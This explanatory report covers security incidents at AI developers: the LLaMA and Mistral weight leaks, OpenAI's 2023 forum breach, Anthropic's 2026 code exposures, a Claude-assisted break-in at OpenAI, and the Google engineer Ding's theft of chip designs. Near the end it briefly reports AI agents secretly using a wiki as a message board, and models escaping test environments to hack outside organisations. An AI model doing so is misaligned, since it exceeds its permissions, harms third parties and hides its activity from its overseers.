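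The Mistral leak suggests that giving customers only a quantised copy does little to limit a company's losses. Before Mensch confirmed the leak, another user had converted miqu back into a higher-precision format. The conversion couldn't restore the lost digits, but the resulting file was easier to train further, and Labonne expected improved versions to follow. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral or the customer had quantised the leaked copy.

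### What a watermark can do after a leak

A developer can watermark a model by making tiny changes to selected weights, in a pattern only the developer knows how to find. It can also train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, then enter that phrase into a suspected copy and check for the same answer.

A developer can show that a leaked model is its own if every copy carries the same mark, but to find out which recipient leaked it, the developer has to mark each recipient's copy differently. These marks take very little space. Seventeen bits can number 131,072 recipients, more than the requests Meta had reported for LLaMA by July 2023, and a developer can repeat those bits many times throughout the file so that some survive damage.

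Whether a mark survives quantisation depends on how the developer made it. If the developer changed a weight from 0.3271 to 0.3274, rounding it to 0.3 erases the mark. Two recipients can also look for such marks by comparing their copies. Marks in the model's behaviour generally survive rounding better, though further training may weaken them. Mensch described the leaked file as quantised and watermarked, so Mistral either used a mark that survived the rounding or added it afterwards.

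Even a perfect watermark can identify only which copy leaked, not whether the recipient uploaded the file, lent it to a colleague or lost it to a hacker. Mistral knew within three days that a customer's employee was responsible, but Mensch didn't explain how it found out. The watermark may have led Mistral to the customer, or the customer may have admitted the leak.

Meta had less evidence of who leaked its model. If Di Ferrante's official copy and the leaked one matched exactly, Meta can't have marked each copy separately. Its best clue was probably the download link the leaker left in the torrent by mistake.

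### Four ways to share a model with outsiders

Meta and Mistral made the same basic mistake. They decided carefully, or fairly carefully, who should receive the weights, and then had no control over what the recipients did. Vetting can reduce this risk, but it works badly with large numbers of people. Suppose that each recipient independently has a 1 in 200 chance of passing the file on. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

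1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which is about 2.5 percent for five recipients, about 10 percent for the 20 people whom RAND would let copy the weights at SL3, and more than 99 percent for 1,000. The 1 in 200 is invented, but almost any plausible figure gives a similar result for a group as large as the one Meta invited to apply. Mistral had only a few early customers, but each customer was an organisation, and any employee who could open the file could leak it.

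The most reliable remedy is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers and let outsiders use the model remotely, as the senators suggested. This would have prevented both leaks, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already did it with their newest models. But many researchers need the weights themselves, for instance to trace how a model arrives at a biased answer or to test a new way of retraining it, and an ordinary API doesn't allow that. Remote access would therefore have defeated much of Meta's purpose in sharing LLaMA. Some businesses also refuse to send confidential data to another company's servers.

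Marking each copy takes little effort and doesn't restrict researchers' work. It helps mainly by deterring leaks, so recipients have to know about the mark and believe the developer would act on it. Mistral used a watermark and still had a leak, and Mensch's good-humoured reaction is unlikely to have deterred anyone else.

A developer could also send encrypted weights that only approved hardware can decrypt. The chip first proves to the developer that it is running approved software. It then receives the key and decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the customer's other programs can't read. This would suit a bank that wants to run a model in its own building. It is less suitable for researchers who want to study the model's internals. A determined customer also has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Neither Meta nor Mistral is known to have used this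 method for the models that leaked.

Finally, a developer can remove the risk of a leak by publishing the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 and Mistral did with some of its models. The developer then gives up control of the model, which is a serious mistake unless the model is harmless. Mistral isn't known to have changed how it delivers unpublished models to customers after the miqu leak.

### Whether rivals reacted

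Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, discussed the LLaMA leak in his newsletter on 6 March 2023, three days after the torrent appeared. CyberScoop reported that he worried each new model in wide circulation made it more likely that somebody would discover a truly dangerous ability in one, and that he described a "race to the bottom" towards spreading models as widely as possible. Clark was concerned with how governments might control the spread of models, and the quoted passages don't cover how Anthropic guarded its own.

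Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument at a Senate hearing that July. Senator Blumenthal's office quoted him in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* as saying that open models were going down "a very dangerous path" as they grew, and that once a developer releases a model without controls, "it is entirely out of your hands". That accurately describes what happened to LLaMA, but it is also what one would expect from a company that sells access to a closed model. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, had complained to VentureBeat a few weeks earlier that sellers of closed models see open ones as competition they would be glad to be rid of.

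None of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Cohere, a Canadian developer, is known to have cited either leak as a reason for changing its security in the twelve months after it, though any of them could have made such a change privately. Several leading developers promised the White House in July 2023 to protect their unreleased weights, but they did so as part of a wider set of AI safety commitments, so the promise isn't good evidence of a reaction to LLaMA.

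Closed developers had little to fix after the LLaMA leak, since they didn't send weights to outside researchers, and it would be unfair to count their inaction in that case as negligence.

The argument is weaker if the lesson of the leaks is that people allowed to hold a file sometimes give it away. Closed developers have employees with access to their weights, and some run their models in other companies' data centres. Cohere also installs models on customers' systems, which is close to the arrangement that failed at Mistral. The leaks gave these companies good reason to count the people who could copy their weights and to consider what would happen if one of them did. Some companies may have done this, but nothing public shows it.

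Mistral is the best candidate for a rival that learned from the LLaMA leak. Two of its founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on LLaMA at Meta and helped start Mistral shortly after the leak, which they almost certainly knew about. When Mistral later gave its own weights to customers, it watermarked them. But Mistral hasn't said that the leak was the reason, and any company that lends out a valuable file might think of marking it.

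The answers to the five questions therefore give little support to the idea that either leak made rivals tighten their security.

| Question | LLaMA, March 2023 | Mistral, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Did rivals know, and from when? | Yes, within days | They could have known from 31 January, when Mensch confirmed it publicly |
| Did a rival change a control afterwards? | None known at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Cohere; Mistral watermarked a model it shared | None known |
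| Does the change address the route? | Partly: a watermark may help trace a leak but can't prevent one | No known change to judge |
| Was the change already under way? | Unlikely, since Mistral didn't yet exist | No known change to judge |
| Does another cause explain it as well? | Yes: Mistral had a commercial reason to mark its copies | No known change to judge |

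## The breach of OpenAI's internal forum and its late disclosure

The breach of OpenAI's internal forum, the company's first known loss, stayed private for more than a year because OpenAI told only its staff and board. By contrast, rivals heard about the LLaMA and Mistral leaks within days.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the company lost algorithmic secrets but no weights. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, and The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* reprints the article in full.

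OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The executives kept quiet for two reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. The first reason explains why OpenAI felt it owed nobody a warning, but it has no bearing on how valuable the stolen discussions were. The second was a guess, which the FBI was better placed to check than OpenAI, and even a private thief could still sell secrets to a government.

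Nearly all of this rests on two people who spoke to the Times anonymously. There is little doubt that the breach happened, since a former employee had already alluded to it publicly, and the Times quoted OpenAI's spokesperson and its head of security, neither of whom disputed it. The extent of the loss is less certain. The two sources said the hacker got no further than the forum, but they were presumably passing on OpenAI's own finding. The article doesn't explain how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or which discussions the hacker copied.

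A breach of a staff forum is damaging even if the model weights are safe. Engineers use these forums to compare what worked and what failed, and a list of failures can save a competitor months of work. Limits on outgoing data hardly help, because text files are small. If 500 employees each wrote 1,000 words every working day for a year, the plain text would total about 750 megabytes, which is within a monthly limit of one gigabyte.

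### What rivals missed during the delay

The Times article appeared about fifteen months after the staff meeting. Until then, a rival lab could have reacted only if it had heard about the breach privately.

Those fifteen months mattered because the leading developers were making their first public promises about security. They made their commitments to the White House in July 2023, three months after the staff meeting. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The people who wrote those documents may well have believed that no one had yet stolen secrets from a leading laboratory.

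OpenAI had told its whole staff of several hundred people about the breach, and any of them might later have moved to a rival, so word could have spread. It is unknown whether anyone passed the news on.

The first public hint came in June 2024, a month before the article, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, mentioned "a major security incident" in a podcast interview. A rival's security team could have learned from the interview that an incident had occurred, but not what had happened.

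The Gordon-Loeb model gives a rough estimate of what a company loses by not knowing about such a breach. The invented developer from the earlier table would lose $10 billion in a theft and puts the risk at 2 percent. If the true risk is 4 percent, as news of a rival's breach would have revealed, the developer spends $13.1 million on security when it should spend $19 million. Its spending and expected losses then total $41.4 million instead of $39 million, so underestimating the risk costs it about $2.4 million.

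Suppose the risk really is 2 percent, but an account of the breach would have revealed a fix twice as effective. Without that account, the total is $27.3 million instead of $19.5 million, so the missing details cost nearly $8 million, over three times as much as the missing warning. The exact figures mean little, but they illustrate why the content of a disclosure can matter as much as its date. When news of the OpenAI breach finally came out, it warned rivals but didn't give them the details.

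That same week, OpenAI responded quickly to a security problem that had become public. On 2 July 2024, an engineer posted that the ChatGPT app for Mac was storing users' conversations unencrypted. OpenAI had fixed the problem by 5 July, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024).

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Inside OpenAI, the breach started an argument about whether the company took security seriously. Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal its technology as easily as the hacker had.

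Aschenbrenner's job was to help ensure that future AI didn't cause serious harm. According to thezvi's summary of his podcast interview, in *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo about protecting weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and sent it to the board after a security incident. The Times identified that incident as the forum breach.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one unnamed person and wrote that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked.

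In the June interview, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's human resources department had formally warned him for sending the memo to the board, and had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he said the company later told him that raising those concerns was a reason for his dismissal.

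Aschenbrenner also said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that more advanced AI would need, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, NDTV reported. OpenAI considered some of its contents sensitive, but he disagreed. Morris instead describes the accusation as leaking to journalists.

OpenAI denied that he had lost his job because of the memo. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had made since leaving about its work.

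Outsiders can't settle why OpenAI fired him, but both sides agree that he warned the company about its security while he worked there. If his account of the reprimand is right, other employees had a reason to keep similar worries to themselves, and a company that discourages such warnings will find its weaknesses later.

### OpenAI's security measures in 2024

OpenAI began taking public steps on security about a year after the staff meeting. On 3 May 2024 it published a post on secure infrastructure for advanced AI, which called for six kinds of protection, including chips that would keep weights encrypted until they are used, stronger isolation between networks, and better physical security at data centres. The post was mostly a proposal for the whole industry. A second post, in June, described controls that OpenAI said it already had, such as requiring several people to approve access to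 stored weights and restricting where its research systems could send data.

On 28 May OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, joined both the board and the committee in June. Woollacott reported in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* that the committee was due to present its findings in September.

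All of this happened before 4 July, so bad press about the forum can't have caused it. The breach itself may have, since OpenAI's leaders already knew about it, but the company didn't give it as a reason. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. US prosecutors had charged a Google engineer in March with stealing AI secrets, and two leaders of OpenAI's safety research had resigned two weeks before it formed the committee. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT".

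The spring measures also had little to do with how the hacker got the secrets. Encrypted weights and isolated data centres protect models, but the hacker read employees' messages. The committee's recommendations, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after the breach had become public, addressed it more closely. They included dividing up internal information more strictly, which limits what a hacker can read after breaking into one account, and hiring more security staff to keep watch around the clock. OpenAI divided up information much more strictly in 2025, after its dispute with DeepSeek.

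The September document also raised the idea of an industry centre where AI developers could share information about threats. Such a centre might have let OpenAI warn its rivals in 2023 without telling the public.

### Anthropic's accidental exposures in spring 2026

Three more recent episodes became public much faster. The first two were Anthropic's own mistakes. According to BeyondMachines, a wrong setting in its website's content management system exposed about 3,000 unpublished items on 26 March 2026, including draft blog posts and details of Claude Mythos, then an unreleased model. Anthropic attributed the exposure to human error.

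Five days later, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Companies usually scramble such code before distributing it. Anthropic had included a file that let anyone unscramble it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The code ran to more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

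Shou announced the find on X, where millions of people saw the post, and Anthropic confirmed it the same day. The company called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. It withdrew the faulty version, but by then users had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

Anthropic was right that nobody had broken in, but competitors could still read the code. VentureBeat put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion and called the leak a blueprint for anyone building a rival. The code didn't contain the weights of the model that Claude Code runs on. It did include an "Undercover Mode", meant to stop Claude from revealing Anthropic's internal codenames.

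Prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee that even the company that made the mistake will learn from it. Outside programmers found that an earlier version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* counted the new leak as the second in a year, so any check Anthropic added after the first did not prevent another.

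Anthropic's main rivals had less reason to respond, because OpenAI and Google had deliberately published the code of their own command-line programming tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in 2025. They could learn more from Anthropic's code than from its packaging mistake, although the mistake was a useful warning to any company that distributes software it wants to keep secret.

### The ChatGPT break-in of 2026

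In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI with help from Claude Opus 5, a model made by its rival Anthropic. They started at OpenAI's public help forum on 23 July, then took over employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One of those accounts had access to the private repository holding the core source code of OpenAI's systems, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

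The researchers proved their access by submitting a harmless proposed change to the repository, then stopped without reading the code. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) quotes them as saying the whole effort took less than 72 hours.

Hacktron said OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving its report. OpenAI paid the team $6,500 on 1 September, The Hacker News reported. The payment was only for the flaw in OpenAI's own login system, because its reward programme didn't cover the forum software, which another organisation makes. Hacktron published a detailed technical account in mid-September. The Wall Street Journal interviewed the team, and Rao (2026) relayed in the Semafor article *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the breach was the latest in a series.

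This break-in may have gone deeper than the one in 2023, because it reached the source code. But it did no known harm, and it gave other companies much more information they could act on. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) reported that Hacktron warned everyone who ran the same forum software to rebuild their installation, so a rival could check for the problem that day. The roughly seven weeks between discovery and publication also helped by giving OpenAI time to fix the flaw before criminals could read about it.

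| Exposure | When the company knew | When the public knew | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | That a hacker had got in, but not how |
| Claude Code's source | 31 March 2026 | The same day | The exact mistake, and the code itself |
| OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts | Late July 2026 | Mid-September 2026 | The method in detail, after OpenAI had fixed its part |

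OpenAI does not deserve all the credit for this improvement. Outsiders found both the Claude Code leak and the ChatGPT flaw and would have published their findings whatever the companies preferred, whereas the 2023 hacker had no such interest in publicity.

OpenAI has nevertheless volunteered some incidents that it would probably have kept quiet about in 2023. In April 2026 it announced a problem with an outside developer tool and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or its intellectual property (Abraham, 2026, *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool*). In May, according to The Hacker News, it disclosed that malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen a small number of login credentials from internal code repositories, without affecting users. In 2023, one reason OpenAI didn't disclose the forum breach was that no customer data had been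 taken. New incident-reporting laws may explain part of the change.

OpenAI doesn't always disclose incidents promptly. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the company stayed quiet for weeks after its AI agents used a German wiki as a message board.

### Whether rivals reacted

A quick disclosure clearly prompted a rival to act in one case, though that case didn't involve a theft from a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to check the logs of its own tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, found three intrusions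 by its own models and published the result on 30 July.

That took days, and it was possible because OpenAI had described the problem specifically enough for Anthropic to know where to look. But Anthropic later said its first analysis had been "constrained due to our desire to disclose incidents in a timely manner", as quoted by Slashdot.

The evidence about the forum breach is much weaker. When the Times made the hack public, it wrote that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were "already locking down their technical operations", so whatever Anthropic was doing had started before the public knew about the hack.

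Anthropic's view of the danger would also have made the news less alarming to the company. In June 2024 its president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that the theft of its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might speed up something for a bad actor later on. A company that believes this will still want to protect its commercial secrets, but it can reasonably put off the most expensive defences until its models are more dangerous.

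The best-documented tightening at a rival after July 2024 came in May 2025, when Anthropic adopted stronger protection for its model weights, including limits on outgoing data. It made the change as it released a more capable model, because it said the model might help people make weapons. These controls would have done little to protect a forum where engineers exchanged messages.

A rival lab may still have reacted privately, for example by restricting who could read its internal discussions or by moving the most sensitive ones to a separate system.

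| Question | OpenAI's forum breach |
|---|---|
| Did rivals know, and from when? | Publicly from 4 July 2024, with a vague hint in June; perhaps earlier through private contacts |
| Did a rival change a control afterwards? | Yes: Anthropic strengthened the protection of its weights in May 2025 |
| Does the change address the route? | Hardly: the hacker took employees' discussions, not weights |
| Was the change already under way? | Largely: Anthropic had committed itself to stronger security for more capable models in September 2023 |
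| Does another cause explain it as well? | Yes, and better: Anthropic attributed the change to the abilities of its new model |

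## Employees who copied files: the Google chip case and later lawsuits

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his work laptop to copy the company's plans for AI supercomputers over the course of a year. Unlike the hacker who read OpenAI's forum, he did not have to break in. Because the case went to trial, outsiders know more about how this theft happened than about any other at a leading AI developer since 2023.

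Google trains its models on thousands of chips working together, including tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys. It hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs these systems, so he had good reason to read confidential documents about both kinds of chip. The documents he took covered the design of the TPUs, the machines built around both TPUs and GPUs, the software that coordinates them, and a network card that moves data between them quickly. They didn't include model weights. Expert witnesses for the prosecution testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

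### How Ding copied the files

From his first day at Google, Ding copied text or took screenshots from the company's internal website and saved them in Apple Notes on his work MacBook, The Wire China reported from the trial. His lawyers said these were personal notes to help him remember what he had worked on.

In May 2022, while looking for a job in China, he had a call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. On 21 May he converted 129 of his notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 that prosecutors called trade secrets.

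That June, Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. In August, its chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge wasn't once they had left the job. The law makes roughly the same distinction, and Ding had already violated it by copying Google's files.

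The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his last upload in this series to 2 May 2023, although the charges cover only the period up to 17 April. By then he had transferred 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages. The usual figure of "more than 2,000 pages" includes only the pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets, and those pages came from 105 of the documents.

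Google had a control in place for nearly every step that Ding took.

| Step | Google's control | How Ding got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying documents into Apple Notes | Only staff whose work required the documents were supposed to have access | His job gave him access |
| Uploading PDFs to a personal account, from May 2022 | Software monitored some transfers, and Google logged uploads | The pasted copies had lost the information that marked them as Google's |
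| Taking a second job, then founding a company | His contract banned conflicting work | He didn't tell Google |
| Staying in China in December 2023 | Google compared office badge records with login locations | A colleague scanned his badge at the office |
| Answering an investigator on 8 December 2023 | He had to declare in writing that he had deleted Google's files | He lied |
| Downloading the files to his own computer, later that month | None, since the files had already left Google's network | No need |

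The monitoring software failed to catch the copying. Such software commonly checks for a confidentiality label, the name of the document's author, or a match with a known file. A Google security manager testified that cutting and pasting had removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The PDF was a new file that Ding had made himself. Screenshots are even harder to catch because software has to recognise the text in an image before it can compare it with anything. The pages Ding uploaded included 4,374 screenshots.

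A limit of one gigabyte a month on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped him either. If each screenshot was one megabyte, which is a guess, the total would have been about 400 megabytes a month.

Access was probably much wider than Google intended. According to the indictment, Google restricted the documents to employees whose duties related to the subject. But Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also argued that Google's confidentiality labels made no sense, because some of the documents had no label and one marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. Defence lawyers present such facts as unfavourably to Google as they can. Still, software that relies on labels will miss unlabelled documents, and an access list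 of 160,000 people does little to narrow down the suspects.

### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding uploading files in early December 2023, more than eighteen months after he started. On 2 December, while in China, he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he was about to change jobs and recruit his colleagues.

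Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning where Ding was, and Fuller testified that the room was very dark and he didn't think Ding was in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's information, and Fuller closed the case.

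That same day, somebody scanned Ding's badge at his office in California. Google had a system that raised an "Impossible Location Signal" if an employee's badge and internet connection were in different places. Prosecutors didn't say in the indictment whether Ding's badge had set it off.

Ding then downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own computer. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so it came after he had promised Google that he no longer had any of its files.

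On 29 December, Google's security team received a tip that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing a month earlier as the head of his own company, Zhisuan. He had left Rongshu that spring and founded Zhisuan to build software to run large clusters of AI chips. According to one of its documents, the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google cut off his network access, locked his laptop, searched his activity records and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also found entrance camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

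Google therefore had the evidence for a year and a half before anyone looked at it. Its logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the theft within days. If Google had checked on 8 December what Ding had uploaded earlier, it would have found the theft three weeks sooner, before he made the second copy. One reasonable lesson for other companies is to check an employee's whole upload history after any alert, instead of accepting the employee's word.

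### Charges, verdict and sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets. A San Francisco jury convicted him of all fourteen on 29 January 2026, after deliberating for about three hours.

The two offences punish the same act but require different intentions. For theft, prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant to benefit somebody other than Google. For economic espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that they didn't need to prove China had ordered or paid for the theft, Courthouse News reported.

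The espionage charges failed because Ding's uploads ended in the spring of 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. He sought state-owned partners and customers then, cited national policy in presentations to investors, and applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits technical experts. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

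Prosecutors answered that a jury could reasonably conclude Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state from as early as May 2022. They also argued that the download in December 2023, when his interest in state partners was plain, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft, and Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

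On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

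Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count had carried up to ten years in prison. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

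The harm to Google is hard to judge. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the trade secrets to anyone, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee, too few to build a supercomputer no matter what documents it had. A well-funded recipient could have done much more with the same files, and Google's controls would have been no more effective against such a recipient.

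### What Google said afterwards

When prosecutors announced the charges in 2024, Google said it had strict safeguards against the theft of its secrets and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. After the verdict, its vice president of regulatory affairs, Lee-Anne Mulholland, said the company was grateful to the jury. Google did not mention a change to its security in either statement.

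Google had a legal reason to keep quiet about any security changes. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and Ding's lawyers relied heavily on the argument that Google hadn't. Announcing that it had found and fixed serious weaknesses would have strengthened their argument.

The verdict shows that the jury considered Google's security measures reasonable, a lower standard than effective. Google had guards, cameras, two-factor logins, staff training and transfer monitoring, and it still lost 14,000 pages to one mid-level engineer. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders like Ding.

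Google's systems detected the 66 files uploaded in December 2023, but the company found the much larger theft only after the tip. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore gives Google slightly too much credit when it says the company "detected the exfiltration, reported it, and testified".

### The staff-screening reports of 2024

The strongest evidence that the case affected other companies is a Financial Times report from 19 June 2024, three months after the first indictment. It said Silicon Valley companies had stepped up staff screening because they feared Chinese espionage. The report named Google and OpenAI and relied on people who worked directly with the companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The investment firm Sequoia Capital had also encouraged some of the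 companies it funds to vet their staff more carefully. Calcalist noted that Sequoia had invested in Musk's xAI.

The measures applied to existing employees as well as applicants. Saxena wrote in a summary of the report for the news site Asia Financial that several private firms were selling screening services. One of them, Strider Technologies, used AI to gather data on how foreign agencies approach their targets, such as through Chinese programmes that offer high pay to scientists and engineers abroad. Its system then flagged people who might need a closer look.

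OpenAI is the only rival developer that PYMNTS and Saxena name, since Google was the victim. OpenAI's tone had changed considerably if Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that its human resources department had called his warning about Chinese espionage racist.

PYMNTS attributes the screening to fears that foreign governments want to use compromised workers, and Saxena attributes it to two years of increasingly urgent warnings from Washington. Neither cites the Ding case as the cause. Sequoia also had its own reason, since US lawmakers had questioned it in 2023 about its investments in Chinese technology. The charges against Ding probably made the warnings more persuasive, because they showed that what officials were describing had happened to an AI company. But the companies would have had good reason to screen their staff even without the charges.

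Screening would also have been a poor defence against Ding himself. A check before hiring would have found little, because Google hired him in 2019 and he first wrote to the Chinese recruiter in August 2020. A system that watched for links to Chinese talent programmes might have flagged him in December 2023, when he was preparing his application to one, but he had taken the trade secrets by then. Repeated checks for undeclared outside jobs would have had the best chance of catching him, because Rongshu's chief executive was introducing him to investors as the company's chief technology officer by April 2023.

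### Suspicion by nationality

The Financial Times also reported a concern that the new screening could feed xenophobia at technology companies, where many skilled workers are of Asian descent. It quoted a security analyst who said that even a person who wished the company no harm could be vulnerable to exploitation by "simply maintaining ties to certain countries," a criterion that would cover anyone with parents in Shanghai.

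The objection follows the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that the first Trump administration started and that led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 after criticism from rights groups. Chhabria raised a similar doubt in April 2025, when he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. At the trial, the prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that wanting to help China succeed was not a crime, but taking somebody else's technology was.

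H.R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser who has counselled technology companies on espionage, responded that the threat from Chinese intelligence was "absolutely real" and that the companies he worked with were doing everything they could to reduce it. He may well be right, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a particular way of looking for a real threat can still be unfair and ineffective.

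Suppose, for illustration, that a company employs 5,000 people with family or business ties to China, and five of them would steal files. If it investigates all 5,000, it puts 999 innocent people under suspicion for every thief, and still misses any thief without such ties. Some of the innocent will leave, and others may stop reporting their contacts abroad, which the security team needs to know about. An alert for anyone who uploads more than a hundred documents to a personal account in a day would affect far fewer people, and would probably have caught Ding on 21 May 2022. The alert is both fairer and better in this case, though a careful thief could evade it by uploading fewer documents each day.

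US politicians have continued to ask about employees' nationality. In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They asked how each company vetted and monitored staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employed, and how many of them could reach model weights or related assets. The letters give companies a reason to improve insider controls, but also to reduce the number of Chinese staff with access, which is easier to report to a senator but does less for security.

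### xAI's lawsuits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a federal court in California. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system in July, shortly before he resigned. xAI said he had already accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. It also alleged that he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and that he later admitted taking some of the files. In early September the judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

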